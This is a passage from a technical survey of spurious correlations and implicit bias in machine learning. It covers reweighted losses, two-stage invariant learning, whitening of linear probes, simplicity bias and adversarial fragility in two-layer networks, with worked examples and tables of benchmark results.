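| Method | Factor 1 | Factor 10 | Factor 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted logistic loss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weighted loss with tail 1/m | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Group-dependent margin | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

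The right weights for a loss with a polynomial tail can be much larger than the ratio of class sizes. Wang and colleagues analysed two classes with orthogonal means and high-dimensional noise, where the larger class has τ times as many training examples and the test classes are equal in size. Their bound on the test error requires weights of about τ³ for the smaller class. When the noise vectors are nearly orthogonal, an example's margin m is roughly proportional to its coefficient in the classifier. If the loss has a tail of 1/m, the coefficient of an example with weight w is also proportional to w/m², so m³ is proportional to w and the coefficient grows only as the cube root of the weight. If one class is ten times rarer, its examples need a weight of 1,000 to contribute as much total signal as the larger class.

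In the same setting, the max-margin classifier's error is at least one eighth when τ exceeds a constant multiple of √n‖μ‖²/√d, where μ is a class mean and d is the number of dimensions. This theorem is about rare classes, and its setting has no spurious feature.

Wang and colleagues tested neural networks on cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 in a ratio of ten to one, and on a 2% sample of CelebA with only 33 images in the smallest group. They trained without regularisation and continued past perfect training accuracy. The reweighted polynomial loss beat the reweighted logistic loss by up to 9 percentage points of test accuracy. Weights of τ³ were not practical, so they used exponents of 1.5 and 2, the largest that kept training stable.

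The comparison with other remedies was closer. On the cats and dogs data, Kini and colleagues' loss scored only 58.6% with settings from the published range, but a wider search raised its score by 10 points, putting it 2 points ahead of the polynomial loss. Ordinary logistic loss on a balanced subsample was a strong baseline. All of these methods need group or class labels, and their ranking depended on how thoroughly the researchers tuned each one.

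### When exact fitting rules out invariance

Changing training so that it finds a different separating classifier may not be enough. Wald, Yona and colleagues proved in *Malign Overfitting* (2022) that in some settings every learning rule that separates the training data fails, even if it does not maximise the margin.

The examples come from two environments, such as two hospitals, and the training data includes each example's environment. An input with label y is y(μ_c + θμ_s) plus Gaussian noise, where μ_c is the core direction and μ_s is the spurious direction, orthogonal to it. The correlation θ is 1 in the first environment and θ₂ in the second. A classifier's robust error is its highest error for any θ between −1 and 1. If the classifier responds at least as strongly to μ_s as to μ_c, setting θ = −1 cancels or reverses the signal, so the robust error is at least 50%.

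Let N₁ and N₂ be the numbers of examples in the two environments, both above 65, and let N be their sum. Let γ be the smallest margin on the training data, divided by the norm of the weights and the typical length of an input. The theorem covers any positive γ up to 1/(4√N) and any θ₂ above −N₁γ/√(288N₂). For all such values there are signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension above N for which three statements hold, each with probability at least 99%:

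- A two-stage method that doesn't fit all the data has a robust error below any target chosen in advance.
- A simple average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, separates the training data with a margin above 1/(4√N).
- Any classifier learned from the data that separates them with margin γ has a robust error of at least 50%, if the directions μ_c and μ_s are random.

The third statement holds because, in very many dimensions, a learner can find μ_c and μ_s only through the training examples. The useful part of its weight vector is a weighted sum of those examples. Since the noise vectors are almost orthogonal, each example needs a positive coefficient to end up on the right side. Each example from the first environment then adds some of μ_s to the classifier, and if θ₂ is zero, nothing from the second environment can cancel it. The learner can keep the first environment's coefficients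 small, but not smaller than γ requires. The spurious response divided by the core response is therefore at least about

(‖μ_s‖² / ‖μ_c‖²) · N₁γ/√N₂.

A strong spurious signal can make this ratio large. The theorem establishes only that such settings exist, and it applies only when the correlation reverses little in training. With 800 examples in the first environment, 100 in the second and the largest permitted γ, θ₂ must be above −0.04. Covering every θ₂ down to −1 requires more than 300,000 examples in the first environment, even if the second has only 66.

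Some invariant classifiers separate the data in these settings, including μ_c, but no learning rule can reliably identify them from the sample. Using a polynomial tail or a group-dependent margin does not avoid this problem if the resulting classifier still separates all the data with margin γ. Subsampling can avoid it, because the classifier does not have to fit the discarded examples.

The two-stage method of Wald and colleagues splits the data in half. On the first half, it computes one classifier per environment by averaging the inputs multiplied by their labels. On the second half, it fits only the two coefficients that combine those classifiers. It sets them to give high margins while keeping the average output on positive examples the same in both environments.

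Suppose θ is 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. Apart from noise, the two classifiers are μ_c + μ_s and μ_c + 0.5μ_s. Subtracting half the first from the second gives 0.5μ_c, which has no spurious part. Because the first classifier's coefficient is negative, the combined classifier tends to misclassify the first-environment examples used in the first stage, so it does not interpolate. The second stage can enforce the condition because it fits only two coefficients, which are too few to memorise the held-out examples.

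In simulations with 800 and 100 examples, five established methods for learning invariant classifiers outperformed ERM in low dimensions but lost this advantage as the dimension grew and they began to fit the training data exactly. The two-stage method remained robust. The evidence from Waterbirds is more modest. Wald and colleagues penalised the difference in the rate of missed positives between the two backgrounds. In ordinary training, the penalty stopped working at about 1,000 random features, where the model began to fit all the data. In the two-stage method, it reduced the difference by about 20% on average at every model size.

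### Retraining the last layer

*Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation: friend or foe?* (Menon, Rawat and Kumar, 2021) and *Last layer re-training is sufficient for robustness to spurious correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) argue that large networks often learn adequate features and fail mainly because of how the last layer combines them. If so, correcting the last layer should be enough. Wald and colleagues list both papers' methods among those similar to their own two-stage procedure.

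Deep feature reweighting, a method from Kirichenko and colleagues, trains a network as usual, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on held-out data with equal group sizes. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for this and other methods. In these results, deep feature reweighting has a worst-group accuracy of 92.1% on Waterbirds and 86.9% on CelebA, with average accuracies of 96.7% and 91.1%. Group DRO, which trains the whole network to minimise the loss of the worst training group, has worst-group accuracies of 90.7% and 89.3%. The two methods perform similarly, although group DRO needs group labels for the whole training set and deep feature reweighting needs them only for the held-out data.

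The Waterbirds experiment of Sagawa and colleagues supports this reply. They trained only a final logistic regression on features from a fixed network, so the rise in worst-group error with model size came entirely from the last layer. The same features gave a low worst-group error after subsampling. But the network had learned these features from a large general collection of photographs, so the result provides little evidence about features learned from biased data alone.

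### Choosing data by what a model memorises

Subsampling and last-layer retraining both need group labels for at least some of the data. Several methods try to avoid needing labels by using how hard an example is to fit as a clue to its group. A network that relies on the background fits the majority easily and has to memorise the exceptions. *The pitfalls of memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for addressing the harm that memorisation can do. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) class that method as logit correction, in which one model's predictions adjust another's outputs during training.

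Fazla and Hashemi use such a correction to select training examples. They first train a model to rely on the spurious feature by repeatedly giving more weight to the examples with the lowest loss. They then train a second model, adding the logarithm of the first model's probabilities to the second model's outputs. The second model learns little from examples where the first gives the right label a high probability, so it learns mainly the core features. In each stage, they score each example by its average loss over training, which approximates how much a model has to memorise the example but takes less computation than measuring it directly.

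If the first model assigns a probability of 5% to a minority example's correct label, the correction subtracts about 2.9 from that example's margin. For large margins, this additive constant is equivalent to a weight of 19, and its effect would fade on separable data like that of any other. The method avoids this problem because it uses the second model only for scores, averaged over all of training, and not as the final classifier.

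The method starts with examples that had high loss in the first stage, which are mostly from the minority. If there is room left, it adds majority examples with varied scores in the second stage. Fazla and Hashemi then trained an ordinary classifier, with the classes balanced, on 10% of the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three random seeds for the selected and random samples. Besides Waterbirds, it covers coloured digits and two sets of photographs with misleading surroundings.

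| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| 10%, random | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| 10%, random with balanced groups | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
| 10%, selected by memorisation scores | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, the selected data did no better than a random sample with balanced groups, so most of the benefit there probably comes from balance. About 5% of Waterbirds examples belong to the minority, so a 10% sample that includes all of them is about half minority. The scores have the advantage of finding these examples without group labels. On the coloured digits and MetaShift, the selected data also beat the balanced sample, though the balanced sample's result on the digits varied by almost 14 points between seeds.

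A single difficulty score is less reliable. Choosing the 10% of examples with the largest prediction errors early in training gave 88.1% on Waterbirds but 35.2% on MetaShift and 28.5% on UrbanCars. As with the subsampling of Sagawa and colleagues, protecting rare groups lowered average accuracy, which fell on Waterbirds from 98.0% with all the data to 92.8% with the selected 10%.

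## Linear probes before and after whitening

A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to the features that a fixed, pretrained network computes. Deep feature reweighting fits such a probe to data with equal group sizes. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) instead left the data unchanged and whitened the features before fitting the probe, transforming them so that they are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. Whitening needs no group labels, but it discards any information in the variances about which directions matter.

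### High-variance directions are cheap

A network's features vary far more in some directions than in others. The eigenvectors of their covariance matrix Σ are uncorrelated directions, and the eigenvalue λₖ is the variance along direction k. If a classifier has weight wₖ along that direction, the direction's contribution to the output has a standard deviation of |vₖ|, where vₖ = √λₖ wₖ. The max-margin problem minimises the sum of the wₖ², which in terms of the contributions is

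Σ vₖ² / λₖ.

A contribution with standard deviation 1 adds 0.01 to the squared norm of the weights if it comes from a direction with variance 100, and 1 if it comes from a direction with variance 1. The margin constraints don't change, so among the classifiers that satisfy them, minimising the norm favours those that use high-variance directions. Holstege and colleagues measure how much a classifier uses these directions with the Rayleigh quotient, wᵀΣw / wᵀw, which is the variance of the output divided by the squared norm of the weights. It is an average of the eigenvalues of Σ, weighted by each direction's share of the squared norm. They call a classifier simpler if its Rayleigh quotient is higher.

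Variances depend on units, and so does the max-margin classifier. For example, three training photographs can each be written as a core value, a spurious value and an incidental detail, all multiplied by the photograph's label. Two belong to the majority, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and one to the minority, (1, −1, 1). The max-margin weights are (5/6, 1/6, 1/3), and a new minority example without the detail, (1, −1, 0), gets a margin of 0.67. If the core feature of the same photographs is measured in units ten times as large, its value is 0.1 instead of 1. The core feature then contributes only 0.05 to the output and the spurious feature 0.95 in magnitude, and the new minority example gets a margin of −0.90. The same core contribution now requires 100 times the squared weight, so the classifier can keep its weights smaller by relying on the spurious feature and fitting the minority training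 example by its detail.

A fixed penalty on the squared weights also biases the probe towards high-variance directions, because it penalises the same sum of squares that the max-margin solution minimises. The bias therefore doesn't depend on training to the max-margin limit.

### Whitening and equal margins

After whitening, every eigenvalue is 1 and the objective is the sum of the vₖ², which is the variance of the output. If the data are centred, this variance is proportional to the sum of the squared outputs. Each squared output equals the squared margin mᵢ², because the label is ±1. The max-margin problem on whitened data is therefore

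minimise Σ mᵢ² subject to mᵢ ≥ 1 for every training example i.

Any margin above 1 now increases the quantity being minimised. If some weights give every example a margin of exactly 1, they are optimal, so whitening leads to the uniform margins that Puli and colleagues sought by changing the loss. In the example with three photographs, the margins are equal only when the model uses just the core feature, whatever the units. Whitening here uses second moments, without centring. Holstege and colleagues prove the same for the linear task of Puli and colleagues when it has fewer dimensions than examples. They also show that for linear models and centred data, spectral decoupling is the same as logistic regression on whitened features with an ordinary weight penalty.

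When there are more dimensions than examples, converting the whitened solution back to the original features yields minimum-norm interpolation. This solution can still depend on the features' units. Suppose that in every training example, the core feature times the label is 1 and the spurious feature times the label is 10. The max-margin weights are then (1/101, 10/101), and whitening doesn't change them because the data vary in only one direction.

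### A limit theorem for noisy features

The main theorem of Holstege and colleagues concerns a task with more noise dimensions than examples. The core feature equals the label plus noise of variance σ². The spurious feature equals an attribute plus noise of the same variance, all multiplied by a scale γ. The attribute's correlation with the label is ρ. There are q noise dimensions with a fixed total variance, the two classes are equal in size, and q and the number of examples n grow together with q/n approaching a constant above 1. Whitened max-margin weights on the core and spurious features then converge to

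(1 + σ² − ρ²) / D and ρσ² / (γD), with D = (1 + σ²)² − ρ².

At σ = 0.1, ρ = 0.8 and γ = 5, the core weight is 0.97 and the spurious weight 0.004. Multiplying the spurious weight by the feature's scale gives a contribution of about 0.02. The scale cancels out of this contribution, so enlarging the spurious feature no longer makes the probe rely on it more. At σ = 0.6, the core feature contributes 0.60 and the spurious feature 0.24. Whitening therefore remains sensitive to the spread of the core feature, as does linear discriminant analysis.

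A least-squares fit to the two features with unlimited data has the same limits. For finite n, the weights are roughly those of a ridge regression with penalty S(1/n − 1/q), where S is the total noise variance. The synthetic experiments of Holstege and colleagues used S = 400 and n = 1,000, and with q = 2,000 the penalty is 0.2, which is too large to ignore. The first two rows below are approximate calculations for these settings, not results from the paper, and assume whitening with the plain sample covariance.

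| Classifier | Core contribution | Spurious contribution | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin, original features | 0.59 | 0.41 | 77% |
| Max-margin, whitened features | 0.64 | 0.28 | 93% |
| Whitened, limit of the theorem | 0.97 | 0.02 | about 100% |

The result depends on the total noise variance staying fixed. In the task of Puli and colleagues, each noise dimension has variance 1, so S equals q and the penalty is q/n − 1, which doesn't shrink as n and q grow together. With 1,000 examples and 10,000 dimensions, the penalty is 9, and whitening leads to the same failure as equal margins did on this task.

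Whitening also works poorly when q is close to n. Some directions then have almost no variance in the training sample, and whitening inflates them enormously. When there are 1% more noise dimensions than examples, the theorem's formula implies that noise adds a standard deviation of about 1 to the output, while the average minority margin is 0.95. Holstege and colleagues saw accuracy collapse at this point, so they used a shrinkage estimator, which adjusts each eigenvalue before whitening. With this estimator, worst-group accuracy was nearly perfect when there were fewer noise dimensions than examples, and well above that of ERM when there were more.

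### Results on three benchmarks

For the benchmarks, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on MultiNLI. They then fitted a logistic regression with a weight penalty to the last layer's features. They balanced the classes and chose the penalty by class-balanced validation accuracy, without group labels. They averaged the image results over ten random seeds and the text results over five.

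On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing. It also improved worst-group accuracy significantly on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. On both image datasets, accuracy averaged equally over the groups rose too. Neither measure weights the groups by their share of the training data, so these results don't show whether whitening lowers accuracy on images with the groups in those proportions. Newer networks gave similar results over three seeds.

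Holstege and colleagues attribute the gains to a lower Rayleigh quotient. Without preprocessing, the probes relied on directions with large eigenvalues, and whitening moved them to directions with much smaller ones. But the same shift occurred on MultiNLI, where accuracy hardly changed. They suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature in this sense, and may be needed to judge whether one sentence implies another.

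This explanation also fails to account for the effect of standardisation, which scales each feature to variance 1 but leaves the correlations between features. Standardisation lowered the Rayleigh quotient, though by less than whitening. On Waterbirds, it did about 10 points worse than no preprocessing and 23.6 points worse than whitening, but it should have helped a little if a lower quotient were enough. The directions that a classifier moves to must matter as well as their variance.

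Whitening added less to methods that already address spurious correlations. On Waterbirds, it improved deep feature reweighting and automatic feature reweighting, which refits the last layer with more weight on examples that the original network predicts poorly. On MultiNLI, it lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.8 points for NeuronTune, which removes features that tend to be large on misclassified examples. The other changes in worst-group accuracy on CelebA and MultiNLI were not significant, possibly because these methods had already reduced reliance on high-variance directions.

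### When the strong directions carry the signal

Whitening helps against a spurious feature only if that feature lies in the high-variance directions and enough of the useful signal lies elsewhere. *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) found that whitening usually harms generalisation when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

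Their theory covers any model whose first layer is fully connected and starts from random weights with no preferred direction. Gradient descent changes that layer only by adding multiples of the training inputs, so the model's predictions depend on the inputs only through the inner products between examples, which measure their similarity. If there are at least as many dimensions as examples, whitening makes all examples orthogonal and equally long. When the whitening is computed from the training and test data together, a test example is equally similar to every training example, and accuracy falls to chance. When it is computed from the training data alone, the model can still interpolate between training examples, but it generalises less well.

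With more examples than dimensions, whitening removes only part of the information. Wadia and colleagues count how many numbers are enough to determine the distribution of the model's predictions. By their formulas, whitening cuts this count by about a third when there are twice as many examples as dimensions, and by about 5% when there are ten times as many. However, the count predicts the loss in performance poorly. For fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, a 20% gap in performance remained even with ten times as many examples as dimensions.

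In a linear model, the variances are useful because they determine how quickly gradient descent learns each direction. Under squared loss, starting from zero, it has learnt a fraction 1 − e^(−λₖt) of the final weight in direction k after time t, where λₖ is the variance in that direction. At t = 5, it has learnt 99% of the weight in a direction with variance 1, but only 5% in a direction with variance 0.01. If the first direction contains signal and the second mostly noise, stopping at t = 5 gives a good classifier. After whitening, both directions have variance 1, so the model has learnt 99% of the weight in each by then. With more examples than dimensions, the fully trained model makes the same predictions with or without whitening, so the harm here comes from losing the benefit of early stopping.

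Wadia and colleagues also trained a linear model on 512 features from an untrained convolutional network, which is close to a linear probe. Training was faster on whitened features, but the best test accuracy was always lower.

Text embeddings, the vectors language models use to represent sentences, give similar results. In *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024) fitted linear classifiers to embeddings from eight models on seven datasets. Whitening lowered the average accuracy for every model. It fell from 79.5% to 76.3% for BERT (768 dimensions) and from 81.5% to 66.2% for LLaMA (4,096 dimensions). They report that accuracy fell in every case, but their table shows one rise, of 0.14 points.

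The largest drop for LLaMA, from 90.4% to 60.8%, was on a dataset of 3,777 examples, fewer than the embedding has dimensions. Wadia and colleagues predict the most harm in this regime. The whitening methods that Forooghi and colleagues tested do not shrink the eigenvalues, so some of the damage may come from inflated noise rather than from the loss of useful variances. A milder correction can even help. When Wadia and colleagues trained a convolutional network with a second-order optimiser, which rescales gradients in much the same way as whitening, its test loss at intermediate strengths of regularisation was lower than with gradient descent.

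Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, added one pixel to each MNIST training image as a spurious feature, at a position that indicated the digit. They varied the pixel's brightness and tested the networks on images without it. Stochastic gradient descent learns strong features first, while Muon learns strong and weak ones at a similar rate. Stochastic gradient descent reached the higher peak accuracy when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright. These are the best accuracies at any point in training, and finding that point requires test images without the pixel. Still, they show that learning the dominant feature first can help or hurt on the same task, depending on whether the digit or the pixel dominates.

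A second experiment has no spurious feature. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network to translate four symbols from seven input formats into seven output formats, using only some of the 49 format pairings. With stochastic gradient descent, the network learnt a shared representation of the symbols and translated the unseen pairings correctly. Spectral gradient descent fitted the training pairings equally well but failed on the rest. Here the strongest directions contained the structure common to all the formats.

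### Ridge regression and the cost of ignoring the background

Whitening can improve accuracy under a shift while reducing it on ordinary data. Bombari and Mondelli measured both effects in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. They replaced an example's core feature with one from an unrelated example, such as a truck in place of a boat, and kept the background. The covariance C between the model's output on this altered input and the original label measures how much the model relies on the background, and is zero if the model ignores it.

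They study linear regression in which the label depends only on the core feature, plus noise. Without a penalty, and with more examples than dimensions, C is zero on average over the label noise, however strong the correlation between the features. A ridge penalty changes this. Suppose each core coordinate has variance 1 and a spurious partner with variance B², and the two have a correlation of 0.8. The high-dimensional formula of Bombari and Mondelli then reduces to

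C = 0.64 B²τ / ((1 + τ)(B² + τ) − 0.64 B²),

where τ is an effective penalty that grows with the chosen one. At τ = 0.1, C is 0.006 for B = 0.1, 0.11 for B = 1 and 0.14 for B = 10. The penalty makes weak directions expensive, so a spurious feature with little variance gets almost no weight. For B = 1, C rises to 0.2 at τ = 0.6 and then falls back towards zero, because a very strong penalty shrinks the whole output.

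Bombari and Mondelli proved that if the core coordinates are uncorrelated and there are enough examples per dimension, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in the range where C is positive and still rising. They then whitened only the backgrounds of CIFAR-10 images of boats and trucks, to varying degrees. More whitening reduced C but raised the test loss on ordinary images, as expected if blue backgrounds help identify boats.

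The result for unpenalised regression doesn't carry over to overparameterised models. Bombari and Mondelli trained a two-layer network on coloured digits and on the boats and trucks, and C stayed well above zero even with almost no penalty. To explain this, they proved that a random-feature model with many more parameters than examples, even one trained without a penalty, makes nearly the same predictions as a linear regression with a ridge penalty. This hidden penalty depends on the nonlinearity. With 2,000 examples, it was about 0.05 for tanh and 0.005 for a nearly linear function, and only the tanh model relied noticeably on the spurious feature when trained without a penalty.

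## Two-layer networks: simple features and small perturbations

Linear probes and random-feature models combine fixed features. When gradient descent also trains the hidden layer, it determines which features the network computes, and in general the theory guarantees only a KKT point of the max-margin problem. Researchers have proved stronger results for some two-layer networks. Some of these results describe the first steps of training and others describe its limit, so a preference that appears early may not last.

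### Networks that ignore a harder feature

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces a classifier needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. In one of the paper's datasets, each of 50 features predicts the label perfectly. One is linear, with positive examples between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. The other 49 are 5-slabs, in which the two classes occupy five alternating bands, so separating them takes four thresholds.

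To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of some features among the test examples, which destroys their relation to the label. Shuffling all 49 slab features had no effect on the predictions, while shuffling the linear one reduced performance to chance. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. The networks were capable of learning the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy when trained on the same number of examples without the linear feature.

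They found the same pattern with images made by joining an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class combined the digit 0 with a car, and the other combined the digit 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit and ignored the photograph. One of them, GoogLeNet, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

The preference can also lower accuracy on data like the training data. Shah and colleagues combined a noisy linear feature, which was only 95% accurate, with 7-slab features that predicted every label correctly. Even after a search over training settings, fully connected networks ignored the slabs and scored only 94% to 95% on new data. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they must have memorised most of the examples that the linear feature gets wrong. As in the linear task of Puli and colleagues, the networks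 memorised these exceptions instead of learning a feature that was always correct.

All of these datasets are artificial. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) attribute the use of such datasets to the lack of a general definition of a feature. They propose a rigorous definition of simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

### What simplicity costs in margin

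A classifier that uses only one of many features has a decision boundary closer to its training examples than necessary. Suppose that changing any one of 50 features by 0.1 reverses the label it indicates. A classifier that uses one feature then fails after a change of length 0.1, while one that takes a majority vote fails only if at least 25 features reverse, which takes a change of length 0.1 × √25, or 0.5. With d features, the distance to the majority-vote boundary grows like √d.

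Shah and colleagues confirmed this weakness by searching for a single small perturbation that would make a network misclassify most inputs. For the joined images, 99.3% of the perturbation fell on the digit. Adversarial training, which trains on perturbed inputs, increased the distance somewhat, but the networks still did not use the complex features.

They also proved a version of the result for data with one linear feature that takes values ±1, a 3-slab with one class at 0 and the other at ±1, and d − 2 dimensions of noise. After a bounded number of steps, the network classifies almost all new data correctly, and its weights on the linear feature are larger than those on the slab by a factor of about √d, up to logarithms. The linear feature always has the sign of the label, so every example pushes its weight in the same direction. The slab's values of −1 and +1 push in opposite directions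 and largely cancel while the weights are small.

This result applies to the start of training, in a network that trains only its first layer with the hinge loss. It doesn't show what solution training with the logistic loss would reach after much longer.

The network may still follow the max-margin bias, because the network theorems concern the normalised margin, not the distance from an input to the boundary. The two are equivalent for linear models but can favour different networks. The table compares two ReLU networks without bias terms on the theorem's dataset, and its figures do not come from the paper. Each entry is the smallest squared norm that gives every example a margin of 1.

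| Values of the linear feature | Linear feature only | Linear feature and slab |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 4 | 4.8 |
| ±0.1 | 40 | 24 |

The network in the last column has two hidden units for the class at ±1, one for each side of the slab. When the linear feature is as large as the slab, the smallest weights do not use the slab, so the simple solution also has the largest normalised margin. When the linear feature is ten times smaller, using the slab allows a much smaller norm. Shah and colleagues report that their theorem still holds when the linear feature has a much smaller margin than the slab. In that case, early training leads away from the max-margin solution.

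### Symmetric data and three extra points

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, proved that for one class of datasets, maximising the margin favours a simple classifier even at the end of training. Their networks use leaky ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and multiply negative ones by a constant α between 0 and 1. The data must be linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that whenever x is in the training set, −x is there too with the opposite label. Under these conditions, every network with the largest possible normalised margin is linear and has the same decision boundary as the linear max-margin classifier.

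The proof pairs each hidden unit with a mirror image whose weights all have the opposite sign. The two units together compute a linear function, because the leaky ReLU satisfies φ(z) − φ(−z) = (1 + α)z. If we pair every unit this way and rescale the weights to their original total norm, the new margin on x is the average of the old margins on x and −x. The smallest margin therefore cannot fall, so at least one maximum-margin network is linear, and a further step shows that they all are.

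If the initial weights are small enough, gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps finds this solution with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(m−1)) for a network with m hidden units, or 99.8% with ten units. While the weights are near zero, each hidden unit turns towards the average of the inputs multiplied by their labels, or towards its opposite. The network then behaves as if it had only two units, and these converge to the max-margin classifier. The small initial weights matter because a symmetric dataset can also have KKT points with curved boundaries and smaller margins.

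The agreement is fragile. Lyu and colleagues showed that three extra positive examples are enough to break it for any linearly separable dataset. Let w* be the direction of the original max-margin classifier. If the first coordinate is measured along w* and the second at right angles to it, the new points are

(H, 0), (ε, K) and (ε, −K),

where H and K are large and ε is small. From a small start, gradient descent still converges to a network with a straight boundary, but its normalised margin is now smaller than the best possible.

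The reason is the same as in the second row of the table. The points (ε, K) and (ε, −K) lie very close to the straight boundary, so the network needs large weights to give them a margin of 1, much larger than a network with a separate hidden unit for each point would need. But these two points nearly cancel in the average that guides early training, while the distant point (H, 0) pulls that average towards w*. The early bias towards a linear function then never disappears. Adding just these three points is more than a slight change to the data, because they have to lie far from the origin.

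### Accurate but easy to fool

The margin bias can also produce a fragile classifier on its own, without the effects of early training. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved this for two-layer ReLU networks on data that form k clusters in d dimensions. Each cluster has a single label and a centre of length √d, and the noise has a standard deviation σ of at most 1 in every direction. The centres must be nearly orthogonal and not too numerous. For ten exactly orthogonal centres, these conditions require about 52 million dimensions if σ is 1, but only about 3,400 if σ is 1/√d. The training set must have at least k(ln d)² examples, so that it almost certainly includes examples from every cluster.

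With high probability, three statements then hold when d is large enough:

- Every KKT point of the max-margin problem classifies almost all new inputs correctly, however wide the network.
- For every KKT point, a perturbation no longer than a constant times √(d/(c²k)) reverses almost all predictions. Here c is a lower bound on the share of clusters with each label.
- Another network, with one hidden unit per cluster, is also accurate, and reversing its predictions takes a perturbation longer than √d/8.

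Apart from its sign, the same perturbation works for every input and every network that gradient descent could converge to. These results concern the direction in which the weights settle at the end of training.

An example without noise shows why the networks differ. The inputs are 100 orthogonal cluster centres in 90,000 dimensions, each of length 300, and half of them are labelled positive. A network with only two hidden units can give every centre a margin of 1 if one unit responds to all the positive centres and the other to all the negative ones. A change of length 30 can then reduce an input's margin to zero. This change is the sum of 100 steps of length 3, each away from a centre with the input's own label or towards a centre with the other label. Each step lowers the margin by 0.01, and because the steps are at right angles, their combined length is only ten times that of one step.

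The robust network gives each cluster its own hidden unit, with a negative bias that switches the unit off for inputs from other clusters. Small steps along the other 99 centres then have no effect. The input has to change by about 150, half its length, before the margin reaches zero.

The shared units need far smaller weights. For margins of 1, the squared norm of all the weights is about 0.09 for the network with two units and about 200 for the robust one, mostly because of the biases. Minimising the norm therefore favours the fragile network in this example. The theorem is stronger, since it covers every KKT point, not just those with the smallest norm.

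This fragility differs from reliance on a spurious feature. The perturbation combines the directions of all the clusters, and those directions are the features that predict the label in new data. An adversary could produce such a perturbation, but a change in the background of photographs normally would not. The same bias can therefore give good accuracy on ordinary data and poor protection against a deliberate attack.

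### Size and stability

Making the network larger does not resolve this conflict, but it may be necessary for robustness when the data are noisy. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, studied class stability, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Suppose that every classifier in a finite class has an error of at least ε on the true distribution. They proved that any of them whose training error is lower than the best true error by at least ε has a class stability of at most about

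(1/ε) √(p/(nd)),

up to constants, when d is large. Here n is the number of examples, and p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers, which plays the role of the number of parameters. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, a condition under which smooth functions of the input rarely stray far from their average.

A model therefore needs about nd parameters, not just n, to fit noisy data and keep a fixed distance from the boundary. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, with 784 pixels each, nd is about 47 million. This is only a rough guide, because the theorem's constants are unspecified and the images may vary in far fewer than 784 directions. Von Berg and colleagues prove a similar result for infinite classes, using a stricter measure of stability.

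The results of Frei and colleagues show that having many parameters does not guarantee robustness, because their networks remain fragile at any width. They also show how much the number of parameters required depends on noise. In the example with 100 clusters, the smallest training set the theorem allows has about 13,000 examples, so nd is more than a billion, yet the robust network has only about nine million parameters. This does not conflict with the bound of von Berg and colleagues, which applies only when no classifier in the class is perfect, because the clusters are almost perfectly separable.

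Von Berg and colleagues trained networks of different widths to at least 99% training accuracy. On CIFAR-10, wider networks had greater class stability and higher test accuracy, though the fully connected ones reached only about 50%. Weight norms did not follow test accuracy in the same way. Von Berg and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent is biased towards stable classifiers, and give no bound for data from a different distribution.

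### A spurious feature that comes first

Other work studies how the order of learning affects spurious features. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed inputs with d coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two coordinates, +1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. Neither coordinate alone predicts the label. The third coordinate is a spurious feature that equals the label in all but a minority fraction λ of examples. The remaining coordinates are noise.

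They trained both layers of a ReLU network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on the logistic loss, with a fresh batch of examples at every step. Their theorem uses about log(d) divided by the learning rate steps, which would be enough to learn XOR if the spurious feature were absent. When the feature is present, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and to 0% on the minority as d grows.

The spurious weight starts growing before the XOR weights do. Like the linear feature of Shah and colleagues, a single coordinate that agrees with the label on average produces a clear gradient from the first step. The gradient for XOR depends on how the hidden units already combine two coordinates, and at random initial weights they hardly combine them. Both kinds of weight then grow roughly exponentially, but the growth rate of the XOR weights is smaller by a factor of about √d. The majority examples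 reach large margins before the network has learnt XOR, so their gradients fade, as in gradient starvation, which suppresses the growth of the XOR weights for the rest of the run.

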